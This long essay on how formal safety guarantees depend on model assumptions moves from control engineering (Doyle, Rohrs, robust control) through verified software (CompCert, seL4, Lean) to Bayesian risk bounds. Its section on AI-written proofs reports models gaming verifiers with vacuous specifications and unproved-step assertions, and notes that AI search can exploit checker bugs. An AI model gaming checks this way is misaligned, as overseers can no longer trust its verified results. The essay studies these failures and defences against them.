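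The optimality theorem is true in every row of the table, but it compares controllers on one model and doesn't cover how they behave on a slightly different one. The warehouse cart's braking model could be wrong by a third without causing an accident, while in the last row of Doyle's example an error of one part in a million is too much. A proof of this kind therefore doesn't show whether "if the model is right" is a mild condition or one that is impossible to meet.

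The margin also shrinks as the designer asks for tighter control or assumes larger disturbances. Doyle pointed out that engineers had often made these changes hoping to make a system less sensitive. His counterexample shows that optimality doesn't guarantee robustness, so he concluded that designers have to check the margins of every design. One counterexample can't show that most LQG controllers are fragile, and many worked well.

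### A stability proof that left out fast dynamics

Adaptive control seems to correct for wrong parameter values in a model, because the controller adjusts its own gains as it runs. In *model reference adaptive control*, the designer specifies how the plant should respond, and the controller changes its gains until the plant responds that way. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several such algorithms were stable for broad classes of plants with unknown parameters.

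Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, objected that all these proofs assumed the designer knew the plant's *relative degree*, roughly the number of successive lags between a command and its effect. Real machines always have extra fast dynamics that nobody has modelled, such as a slight flexing or an electrical delay.

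In their main example, the designer believes the plant obeys dy/dt = −y + 2u and wants the output to follow dy/dt = −3y + 3r, where r is the desired value. The controller sets u = k_r r + k_y y. In the model, gains of k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1 give exactly the desired response. The controller has to find these gains itself, so it changes each one at a rate proportional to the current error times the signal that gain multiplies.

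The real plant has two more lags, each about fifteen times as fast as the part in the model. In the model, every negative value of k_y is stable, however large. With the extra lags, the equation for s becomes

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 − 458k_y = 0.

The *Routh test* determines whether such an equation has only stable solutions. For a cubic s³ + as² + bs + c, it requires a, b and c to be positive and ab to exceed c. Here 31 × 259 must exceed 229 − 458k_y, so the real system is unstable once k_y falls below about −17. In the following steps, k_y falls below that value.

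1. The desired value is constant at 2, and a small wave, 0.5 sin 8t, disturbs the measured output.
2. The controller can't cancel the wave completely, so both the measured output and the error contain a wave of the same frequency.
3. The adaptation rule multiplies these two signals. A sine wave multiplied by itself averages one half, not zero, so the product pushes k_y slightly in the same direction in every cycle.
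4. The output appears to settle into a small, steady oscillation while k_y keeps drifting.
5. Eventually k_y passes the limit, and the whole system becomes unstable.

A constant disturbance had the same effect in the simulations, but it had to be larger to act about as quickly. Reducing the disturbance only slows the drift, which takes about four times as long when the disturbance remaining in the output is halved. The system could also fail without any disturbance if the desired value oscillated at 16.1 radians per second. At that frequency the lags delay the response by half a cycle, so the corrections push the wrong way. An oscillation at 8 radians per second caused no instability. Designers can avoid fast oscillations in the desired value, but they can't choose the disturbances.

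In a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Karl Johan Åström offered another explanation. A constant desired value doesn't give the controller enough information to determine two gains. In the example, the output settles at the desired value whenever k_r + k_y = 0.5. Gains of 1.5 and −1 satisfy this, as do 16.5 and −16, so the gains can drift along a line without any visible effect. The two aquifer models that fitted the same water levels had the same problem. Åström's remedy was to make sure that the input contains strong enough slow oscillations, or else to stop adapting. He summed this up as the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues agreed that richer inputs help, but warned that inputs with too much fast oscillation excite the dynamics that the model omits.

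The dispute made both sides more precise. In a 1983 MIT report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues had written that the algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other methods. In the 1985 paper, they accepted the algorithms where engineers can switch to a backup controller known to be stable, or provide other "safety nets". According to a timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021), researchers went on to develop a series of modifications to counter the instabilities, and industry now uses adaptive control widely.

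One such modification keeps the adapted gains within set limits. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, use it to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose full state the controller can measure. In the example above, stopping k_y at −5 would prevent the failure. But the designer can't calculate the −17 from the original model, so choosing a safe limit requires some knowledge of what that model leaves out.

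### Why a good fit can mislead

Both failures involve a plant that differs only slightly from its model. Fitting models more closely isn't enough to prevent such failures, as two examples from Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems* show.

Engineers often describe a plant by its *transfer function*, a formula in s. The transfer function 100/(s + 1) stands for the equation dy/dt = −y + 100u. Multiplying it by 1/(0.025s + 1) adds a lag of 25 milliseconds. The first example compares

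P₁ = 100/(s + 1) and P₂ = 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²).

If the input switches from 0 to 1 and stays there, both outputs climb towards 100 over a few seconds, with P₂ about a twentieth of a second behind. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* repeats the comparison using simulated measurements, taken every tenth of a second with random errors of about 2 units. It would be very hard to tell from these data which model was right.

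Now add the simplest kind of feedback, called unity feedback, in which the input is the desired value minus the output. P₁ becomes 100/(s + 101), which is stable and settles within a few hundredths of a second. For P₂, the equation for s is

(s + 1)(0.025s + 1)² + 100 = 0,

and multiplying it out and clearing the fractions gives

s³ + 81s² + 1680s + 161,600 = 0.

P₂ is unstable because 81 × 1680 = 136,080, and the Routh test requires this product to be larger than 161,600 for stability.

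| Row | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| s³ | 1 | 1680 |
| s² | 81 | 161,600 |
| s | (136,080 − 161,600)/81 ≈ −315 | 0 |
| 1 | 161,600 | |

The sign changes twice in the first column, so two of the three solutions grow. Together they form a growing oscillation.

The other example compares P₁ with P₃ = 100/(s − 1). If the input is 1, the output of P₁ levels off at 100, while that of P₃ grows without limit. Judging by these outputs, neither plant would be accepted as a model of the other. With unity feedback, however, the closed-loop systems are 100/(s + 101) and 100/(s + 99), which respond at nearly the same speed and settle within about 2% of each other.

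So a good fit to data recorded without feedback is neither necessary nor sufficient for a guarantee about the system with feedback. The recordings of P₁ and P₂ were accurate, but the experiment hardly tested the differences that matter. An engineer could expose those differences by making the input oscillate at 40 radians per second. P₂ would respond half as strongly as P₁ and lag the input by almost half a cycle instead of a quarter. This is an instance of Parker's point that a model adequate for one use may be inadequate for another.

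Control theorists have a distance that takes feedback into account, the *Vinnicombe metric* or ν-gap. Provided that the two plants pass a further technical condition, it is the largest value over all frequencies of

|P₁ − P₂| / √((1 + |P₁|²)(1 + |P₂|²)).

This distance runs from 0 to 1, and Vinnicombe recommended keeping it below a third. P₁ and P₃ are only 0.02 apart. For P₁ and P₂, the textbook gives 0.98, whereas JuliaControl calculates 0.89, which agrees with the formula. Either value is a clear warning, but someone who has only the recordings from the first experiment can't calculate the distance, because the formula needs the response at every frequency.

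### Stating how wrong the model may be

From the early 1980s, control engineers responded by developing *robust control*. The designer states how wrong the model may be and then proves stability for every plant within that limit.

Checking that a controller tolerates wrong numbers in its model can be straightforward. Åström and Murray test a cruise controller designed for a 1,600 kg car by varying the mass up to 2,000 kg, along with the gear and speed, and find that it works throughout the range. Structural errors, which control engineers call unmodelled dynamics, are harder to check. FBSwiki's *Robust Performance*, a summary of the same chapter, explains that the designer can't list the missing processes but can put an upper bound on their combined effect.

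Let P be the model. The designer assumes that the real plant is

P(1 + WΔ),

where Δ can be any stable linear system that never amplifies a wave of any frequency. W is the designer's limit on the relative error, and it can differ from one frequency to another. For example, W = 0.1 at some frequency means that the plant's response there is within 10% of the model's. W usually increases with frequency. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* explain that models tend to be accurate for slow changes and deteriorate for fast ones, partly because identifying the fast effects takes more effort than the application justifies.

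The other quantity is T = PC/(1 + PC), where C is the controller. T describes how the model behaves with feedback, as the ratio of the output wave to a wave in the desired value. The system is stable for every plant in the set if

‖WT‖∞ < 1,

which means that the size of W times T stays below 1 at every frequency. This follows from the *small-gain theorem*. Imagine a wave travelling around the loop. The modelling error multiplies its size by at most |W|, and the rest of the loop multiplies it by |T|. If the product is below 1, the wave is smaller after each trip and dies out. If the product exceeds 1 at some frequency, at least one plant in the set is unstable.

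Checking this condition would have exposed the problem with both misleading models. The peak value of |T| is 17.9 in the first row of the table for Doyle's example, so a constant error in the motor's strength must stay below 1/17.9, or 5.6%, the same limit as before. For P₁ and P₂, the relative error comes from the two extra lags. The next table compares unity feedback with a controller that reacts only a fifth as strongly.

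| | Controller gain 1 | Controller gain 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time constant predicted with P₁ | 0.010 s | 0.048 s |
| Remaining error predicted with P₁ | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Peak of \|WT\| for the two lags | 1.03 | 0.58 |
| Result with the real plant P₂ | Unstable | Stable |

The weaker controller is safe with P₂ and with every other plant whose relative error is no larger, including plants that nobody has thought of. However, it responds about five times slower and leaves a larger error. A designer who considered only P₁ would have no reason to accept these drawbacks, since stronger feedback always looks better in that model.

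The designer also has to choose the right form of error. The form above can't be used to compare P₁ with P₃, because the difference between them is unstable. Another form in the textbook treats the error as an unintended feedback loop inside the plant. Adding such a loop of strength 0.02 to P₁ gives P₃, and the corresponding small-gain product is also about 0.02, far below 1. An engineer who used only the first form would have had no guarantee, even though the system is safe.

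With robust control, a team has to show only that its model's errors stay below W, which can be much easier than showing that the model is right. For the cruise controller, Åström and Murray calculate that the model can be wrong by as much as 87% at the most sensitive frequency, and by a factor of about five for oscillations at 5 radians per second. They conclude that the fast behaviour of the transmission doesn't matter for this design. From the calculation, the team can see where to measure carefully and where a rough figure will do. This is a gain over a bare conditional proof, and it counts against the view that explicit models merely move the problem elsewhere.

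The guarantee still depends on W being large enough. It also assumes that the model and its errors are linear, and a motor stops behaving linearly when it reaches its maximum force. Some AI safety proposals use sets of world models in a similar way, but a warehouse full of people has no obvious equivalent of a frequency response, so choosing the right kind of limit would be much harder.

### What data can say about a set of models

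Robust control needs the limit W, but in the 1980s the available methods for fitting models to data didn't supply it. Smith and Doyle (1992) explain in *Model Validation* that robust control allowed for both measurement noise and errors in the plant model, whereas the most popular fitting methods attributed every discrepancy to noise. This mismatch had held up the use of robust control on practical problems.

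Smith and Doyle therefore asked only whether a model with stated limits on noise and modelling error could have produced a given set of experimental data. If it could not, at least one of the limits is wrong. Passing this test does not confirm the set of models that the limits allow. Poolla and colleagues (1994) treated the same question for measurements sampled over time.

Suppose a model predicts that a plant will respond to a wave of a certain frequency with an amplitude of 1.00. The team claims that the true amplitude is within 10% of this prediction and allows a measurement error of up to 0.05, so any reading from 0.85 to 1.15 is consistent with the claim. A reading of 1.20 would refute it. A reading of 1.12 would not settle it, because the true amplitude could be 1.10 with a measurement error of 0.02, or 1.17 with a measurement error of −0.05, which would put it outside the 10% limit.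 Repeating the measurement would help if the errors were random, but not if the sensor always read low. And no number of readings at this frequency would test the model at other frequencies, or on the same plant when it is hot or worn.

The titles reflect some uncertainty about the word "validation". Smith and Doyle (1989) called an earlier conference version *Model Invalidation*. Hydrologists were arguing about the same word around the same time.

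When data refute a set of models, control engineers can enlarge W until the set accommodates the data. But a larger W makes ‖WT‖∞ < 1 harder to satisfy, and if the condition fails, the engineer has to make the controller weaker and slower or give up the guarantee. Groundwater modellers face no such penalty when they make the repeated readjustments that Oreskes and colleagues criticised. The penalty is an advantage for control engineers because ignorance about the plant reduces performance, which gives the team a reason to carry out better experiments.

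### What engineers add to the proof

Engineers leave room for errors they haven't identified. The weaker controller in the last table has a gain margin above 4 with P₂, according to JuliaControl, so it would remain stable if the plant became four times as strong. It also has a *phase margin* of 47 degrees, which is how much further the response could lag before the system became unstable. Åström and Murray give 45 degrees as the usual minimum in aerospace. In this system, 47 degrees corresponds to about 50 milliseconds of additional delay, whether from a slow computer, a worn valve or something nobody has considered.

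The same approach would have helped the warehouse team. If the cart had started braking 2.1 m from a person instead of 1.5 m, it would have stopped in time on the wet floor, which required 2.0 m, or with the delayed brakes, which required 1.6 m. It would not have stopped in time with both faults together, which required 2.6 m. A margin covers unknown causes only up to a certain size, and a team still needs experience with similar machines to judge what size is reasonable.

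Testing in stages helps find the errors that exceed the margin. Engineers have turned the example of Rohrs and colleagues into such a test for a small unmanned aircraft. They added fast dynamics that the adaptive controller's design didn't include, first in simulations connected to the real flight hardware and then in flight. The simulations can expose a dangerous interaction before a real aircraft is at risk. The procedure also tests the controller in the loop. The comparison of P₁ and P₂ shows that this is essential, because recordings of the plant alone may look fine.

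Finally, engineers restrict where a controller may operate. Åström and Murray didn't check their cruise controller in low gear at low speed, because drivers don't normally use cruise control there. A manufacturer can enforce that habit by preventing the controller from engaging below a certain speed. The backup controllers that Rohrs and colleagues recommended serve a similar purpose when conditions change during operation, as long as a monitor detects the change early enough to switch. In their simulations, the output looked steady while the gain drifted towards its limit. A monitor that tracked the gain could have switched to the backup long before the system became unstable, whereas the output alone would have given little warning.

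## Where formally verified software still fails

A proof about a program may still depend on a model of the physical world, even though programming languages have exact rules. Computer scientists have argued about such proofs for almost fifty years. In 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, discuss it and use the result. They expected nobody to do the same for the long, tedious proof of a working program. Proof-checking software has since weakened that objection, although people still have to read the specification.

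The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in 1988, in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He argued that a proof concerns a program on an abstract machine, which follows its rules by definition, and that only observation can show that a physical computer follows the same rules. Programmers have since verified compilers, servers and operating-system kernels, and other researchers have tried hard to break them, so there is now evidence about where the faults are.

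### Random programs against a verified compiler

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe three years of testing C compilers on randomly generated programs. Their generator, Csmith, avoids the 191 kinds of operation whose result the C standard leaves undefined, so each program has only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the others, that compiler was probably wrong.

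"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reported more than 325 new bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One of the 11 was CompCert, which had a machine-checked proof, covering most of the compiler, that translation preserves a program's meaning.

Six of CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in its unverified front end. One of them made the compiled program treat −1 as larger than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has only 16 bits for a number, but the model set no limit, so CompCert sometimes produced a number that didn't fit. The missing limit was a structural error, like the warehouse cart's missing brake delay. It did little harm because the next tool in the chain rejected such numbers, as the developers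 had relied on it to do.

Csmith is best at finding bugs in the optimising stages in the middle of a compiler. Yang and colleagues found wrong-code bugs in those stages in all the other compilers they tested, but none in CompCert after about six years of processor time. Csmith doesn't generate floating-point arithmetic, strings or recursion, so the result covers only part of C. CompCert's main developer later extended the proofs to the front-end rules that had caused trouble.

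Ordinary testing also sharply reduced the rate at which LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, miscompiled random test programs. Version 1.9 miscompiled about 0.2% of them, while version 2.8 miscompiled only 0.0002%, after developers had fixed dozens of the reported bugs. However, the test programs came from Csmith, the same generator that had found those bugs, so the comparison reveals little about bugs that Csmith can't trigger.

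### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent even when messages go missing or machines crash. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three formally verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each with tens of thousands of lines of code. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications, writing test cases, and deliberately disrupting the network and file system.

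| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in several pieces |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing required the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the proof program had crashed |

IronFleet's server recognised duplicate requests, although its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and that, as they understood it, the property they set out to prove did not require each request to be carried out only once. The proof was correct, but users could easily have expected more from it. The build-tool bug was more serious, because it could make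 the tool accept any program, including one containing a false assertion.

The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the computers agree. They found none, whereas mature unverified systems have many such bugs on record. In one case, however, code that the tools had generated from a verified program crashed because it ran out of stack memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind another. The algorithm was correct, but the proof did not account for memory limits.

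The connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically came to a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to test those parts, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed the toolkit after finding the bugs, so this is a generous estimate of how well it would detect new ones. The three systems were research prototypes, and the study left out faults in the operating system and hardware.

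In a mailing-list discussion of the study, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected to the comparison with unverified systems. He wanted to know which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The study and the compiler tests show that verified parts had very few faults, but not that proof took fewer resources than other techniques would have needed to achieve this.

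### A proof that left out a step

The WPA2 security protocol protected most Wi-Fi networks in the 2010s. A device joining a network first exchanges four messages with it to agree on an encryption key. Researchers had proved that this handshake keeps the key secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could still make a device reinstall a key already in use, which weakened the encryption and could expose some of the traffic.

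The attack did not contradict the proof, since the key stayed secret. But the proof's model did not cover the step in which a device installs the key, so nobody could have used it to prove that step safe. The flaw was in the Wi-Fi standard, so even products that followed the standard correctly were vulnerable. An omission from a shared design can affect every product built on it, rather than just one program, as with an error in connecting code.

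### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with each other. Its developers have proved that its C code meets a detailed specification, and on some processors the proof extends to the compiled binary. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions on which the proofs depend. An earlier article, *seL4*, also included the compiler.

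| Assumption | Current position |
|---|---|
| The compiler is correct | No longer needed on supported processors, where tools check the compiled output |
| About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | The developers review this code by hand |
| The hardware works as the model predicts, and the kernel manages its caches correctly | Researchers dispute the hardware part for modern chips |
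| No device overwrites the kernel's memory | Researchers dispute this for modern chips |
| The hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak | The developers know this to be false |

The last assumption applies only to the proof that secrets don't leak between programs. That proof is valid, but it doesn't cover timing channels, in which one program learns about another from how long operations take.

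The dispute over hardware concerns direct memory access, which lets a device such as a network card write to memory without going through the main processor. seL4's proofs require that such devices are absent or behave correctly. Meier, Liu and colleagues argue in *seL4 as a CPU Driver* (2024) that seL4's hardware assumptions "don't match reality". A modern chip contains several processors, some of which run the manufacturer's own software, and seL4 has no information about what that software does. In 2024 the researchers were developing formal descriptions of such chips from the manufacturers' manuals, using worst-case assumptions. They wanted to show, for each processor, either that it can't reach a given part of memory or that the system has to trust it.

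This criticism is serious, but seL4's list of assumptions made it much easier to state, because critics could quote the exact assumption they thought was false. The developers say that the list lets people decide whether to trust the system by reviewing a few small pieces instead of thousands of lines of code. That is true only if the list is complete, and they admit that for virtual memory the proof checker could not ensure that they included every necessary condition. They also caution that the proved properties vary between platforms, and that users may expect behaviour that nobody has proved.

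### When AI writes the proof

Until recently, experts had to write such proofs by hand. AI systems can now write the program, the specification and the proof, so people have begun to check where this kind of software has faults.

Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a program that compresses files, and proved it correct in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. One of the main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, and the theorem doesn't cover files made by someone else, possibly with malicious intent. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a study similar to the CompCert one, in which another AI agent ran over 105 million tests on lean-zip in April 2026. The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found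 one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs depend on. It also found a crash in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about.

The tool bugs Fonseca and colleagues found were all outside the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. But in July 2026 people found faults in Lean's kernel, the core program that decides whether a proof is valid. Lean (2026) fixed one that Patrick Hulin discovered with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. Six days later Lean (2026) fixed another, which Ramana Kumar had used in an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. According to the developers' account, which skybrian reposted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, they pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report. An independent proof checker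 didn't have the same bug, but Kumar had found a different one in it. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported another bug, which affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

The seL4 developers advise people who doubt their proofs to focus on the assumptions, which they consider much more likely to cause problems than the proof checker. That advice was reasonable for their checker and for people trying to write honest proofs. An AI system that searches for anything a checker will accept is more likely than they are to find a flaw in it, just as a planner is more likely than an ordinary user to find errors in a world model. People can also misread a checker's output. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes a computer scientist who believed he had solved a major problem because Lean marked only a few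 errors in his proof.

Specifications appear to cause problems more often than checkers do. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) states that the quality of specifications written by language models "remains largely unexamined", but two other studies report some measurements.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method in which a model writes verified code. The model attempted 164 simple problems ten times each, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of these, 94.7% had no *postcondition*, a statement of what the result must satisfy, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separate specification. The verifier had mostly confirmed basic properties, such as that the program finishes. Vempaty and colleagues point out that the method's example prompt doesn't ask for postconditions,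 and that a postcondition can be useful without referring to a separate document. They blame the practice of reporting a single "verified" percentage.

Their own method does require such a reference, but 11.5% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 14.8% failed on another. Their example is a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer isn't negative, a program that always returns 0 passes verification.

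*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) studied 500 real software problems from public code repositories. Verification exposed flaws in about a quarter of the solutions that had passed every hidden test. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of the problems without a formal specification and 95.1% when given a correct one. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and most of the others constrained only part of the required behaviour.

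Training can make this worse if it rewards a model whenever the verifier accepts a program. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes an audit that rejects a program if the model has made the problem easier or has told the verifier to accept a step without proof. Telling the verifier to accept an unproved step scores lower than submitting nothing. In training runs with this penalty, such failures fell to nearly zero on one benchmark and to 0.4% of submissions on code generation for another. The penalty covers only tricks that the auditors anticipated.

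AI-written proofs can also expose faults in existing, human-written software. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that an automated system produced more than 1,200 theorems about three such programs and found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

### Why software may be a favourable case

For CompCert and the three distributed systems, failures did move to the assumptions, but there were fewer of them and researchers knew where to look. Doubt about a few hundred lines replaced doubt about tens of thousands, which counts against taking the relocation argument to mean that a proof gains nothing. That interpretation does fit most of the accepted programs in Vempaty and colleagues' test quite well. Those programs had no statement of what the result should be, so the proofs removed very little doubt about whether they did their job.

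The good results also depended on the environment. Chip makers work hard to build processors that behave like the abstract machine in the manual, so the gap Fetzer described is usually small. It never closes completely; the seL4 developers note, for example, that a cosmic ray can change a bit in memory. Engineers also document most of what a program interacts with, including its language, network and processor. The documents can be poor (many functions in one library that the verified systems used had descriptions of three sentences or fewer), but someone designed each component and could, in principle, explain it, which is not true of the people in the warehouse.

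Programmers can also test assumptions about software quickly. Ma and colleagues write a short description of each existing function that a new piece of code calls. The description serves as a small world model, and they test it by running the real function on many inputs instead of verifying the function. In a related check, they compare their formal version of a solution with the real code on at least 100,000 inputs. If the two never disagree, then by the formula used earlier for weather forecasts, the rate of disagreement on inputs of the same kind is below 0.003% with 95% confidence. Testing the cart's braking model as often, at two minutes a run, would take more than four months of braking day and night, and the results would cover only one cart and the floors tested.

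When a program doesn't match its environment, engineers can often change either one. Fonseca and colleagues' bug reports led to fixes in the verification tools, and manufacturers released software updates for WPA2 devices. Engineers have much less power to change a city's streets or the people in them.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't expect such software to outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If he is right, many of the systems people most want to make safe will not be the kind of program these studies examined. A robot maker could reasonably expect a verified braking controller to have few faults of its own, but would need other evidence about how the floor, the load and the people will behave.

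## Guarantees that allow for a wrong model

Several methods accept that the model is partly wrong and still try to keep a guarantee. For example, a robot maker will never know exactly how well every warehouse floor grips, but she may know the worst grip a floor could have, and a proof can start from that. Each method replaces the assumption that the model is right with another assumption, so its value depends on how much stronger the evidence is for the new assumption.

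### Assuming a limit instead of a value

Suppose the warehouse team stops trying to predict how the cart brakes. Its new model states only that full braking slows the cart by at least 0.8 m/s every second, and that the brakes grip no later than 0.3 s after the command. At speed v, the cart then needs at most

0.3v + v²/1.6

to stop. At 2 m/s this is 0.6 + 2.5, or 3.1 m. The team can have the cart brake 3.1 m from a person, or keep the original 1.5 m and limit the speed to about 1.3 m/s. Either rule covers the wet floor, the delayed brakes and both faults together, which defeated the 2.1 m margin.

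Such a model is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. If no behaviour the model allows violates the specification, then no behaviour of the real system does either. But a good outcome that is possible in the model may be impossible in the real system. For example, the new model also allows the cart to stop within a metre, but the real cart may be unable to.

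A limit can be enough where nobody could make an exact forecast, as with Omohundro's mass on a spring. Dalrymple and colleagues include this idea in their definition of guaranteed safe AI, where they ask for a conservative overapproximation of all relevant effects "if feasible".

The cart's guarantee now depends on the two limits. One braking test at 0.7 m/s² would refute the first, but a hundred ordinary stops at around 2 m/s² would hardly support it, because the claim concerns the worst floor the cart will ever cross. The team should therefore test soaked floors, worn tyres and the heaviest loads. This may take less work than building an accurate model, because the team doesn't need to know how the cart brakes on an average day.

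An oil spill that reduces braking to 0.5 m/s² is outside the model. Even at 1.3 m/s, the cart could then need 2.1 m to stop, and it would reach a person 1.5 m away at about 0.8 m/s. The team could lower its limit to include oil, but the cart would then have to go more slowly everywhere. The table assumes a delay of up to 0.3 s.

| Braking of at least | Distance needed at 2 m/s | Highest speed with a 1.5 m gap | Time to travel 100 m at that speed |
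|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s² | 2.6 m | 1.45 m/s | 69 s |
| 0.8 m/s² | 3.1 m | 1.32 m/s | 76 s |
| 0.5 m/s² | 4.6 m | 1.08 m/s | 93 s |
| 0.1 m/s² | 20.6 m | 0.51 m/s | 196 s |
| 0 | No distance is enough | 0 | The cart never arrives |

The guarantee in the last row holds on any floor, but it requires the cart to stay parked. Robust control has the same trade-off, because engineers who allow for more model error must use a weaker controller.

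A model can also be very useful without being sound. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber, which the engineers represented well enough with three extra springs. She notes that this approximation has no certified limit on its error. The model was therefore adequate for table tennis, but the robot's success doesn't show that anyone could have proved something about the real ball.

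### Uncertainty without exact probabilities

The cart's new model is *nondeterministic*, which means it allows any delay from 0 to 0.3 s without assigning probabilities. An ordinary probabilistic model would need a probability distribution over these delays. *Imprecise probability* lies between the two. The modeller keeps a set of probability distributions and calculates the highest and lowest chance of harm across the set.

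Suppose the cart brakes 2.1 m from people, so that it hits someone only if the floor is wet and the brakes are slow. The team is confident that the floor is wet on at most 1% of shifts and the brakes are slow on at most 2%. If the two faults are independent, they coincide on at most 0.02% of shifts. But cold mornings might cause both condensation on the floor and stiff brakes. If the team assumes nothing about how the faults are related, the chance that they coincide could be anywhere from 0 to 1%. A verifier that takes the worst case has to use 1%, fifty times the figure for independent faults.

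The wider range is less convenient but easier to defend. It also shows the team that the most useful thing to find out is whether the two faults tend to occur on the same days. The guarantee still depends on 1% and 2% being correct upper limits.

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability. ARIA is funding researchers to develop a modelling language that can represent it alongside ordinary probabilities, for systems that combine software, physical motion and neural networks.

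Ranges also help a computer reason about quantities that vary continuously. A verifier can't check infinitely many speeds one by one, so it groups them into cells and calculates limits that hold throughout each cell. If one cell contains every speed from 1 to 2 m/s, the verifier has to allow 3.1 m for all of them, although a cart at 1 m/s needs less than a metre. Smaller cells give tighter limits but take more computing time.

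A sceptic doubted that this could work for a model of the wider world, which would have far too many states and actions. Dalrymple replied that the limits can be sound even if the model has infinitely many states, but may be too loose to justify using a policy. The policy then isn't used, which wastes effort but harms nobody. He doesn't expect existing methods to scale well, and he thinks a good framework for building the models is the hard part.

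### Weighing many models at once

A nondeterministic model keeps every possibility open, even as evidence accumulates against some of them. A Bayesian method instead gives each theory an initial weight, called its *prior*, and multiplies it by the probability the theory gave the data. The results, rescaled to add up to 1, are the theories' *posteriors*. Suppose the cart has computed the following posteriors for the next aisle.

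| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm if the cart enters | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Damp floor | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0008 |
| Oily floor | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The products add up to an average risk of about 1.9%. A safety rule that allows risks of up to 5% would let the cart in, even though the cart would probably hit someone if the floor were oily.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for risk estimates that are unlikely to be too low. They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that person is in the minority. Obeying the most pessimistic member would be safe, but some members' theories are much less plausible than others.

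Their first rule selects the theory with the largest product in the last column and uses that theory's chance of harm. Here it selects the oily floor and gives a 90% chance of harm, so the cart stays out. Let w and h be the posterior and the chance of harm for the selected theory, and w\* and h\* the same quantities for the true one. The selected theory has the largest product, so wh ≥ w\*h\*. With enough data, the true theory has the largest posterior, so w\* ≥ w. Therefore h ≥ h\*, and the estimate is at least as high as the real risk.

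The proof requires independent observations from a source that doesn't change, and the theorem doesn't specify how many are enough. An agent that learns as it acts doesn't get independent observations, because its actions affect what it observes next.

The second rule drops that condition. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest chance of harm among the theories it has kept. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

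α < δ × (prior of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is never dropped, so the estimate never falls below the real risk. The reason is that data produced by the true theory rarely count heavily against it. The chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

With α = 0.05, the rule excludes the theory that the floor is oily and gives a risk of 1%. With α = 0.01, it includes that theory and gives a risk of 90%. For 95% confidence, α = 0.01 is justified only if the true theory had a prior above 0.2, while α = 0.05 would require a prior above 1, which is impossible. If the true theory had a prior of one in a million, α would have to be below 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the cart could then be stopped because of some very unlikely theories.

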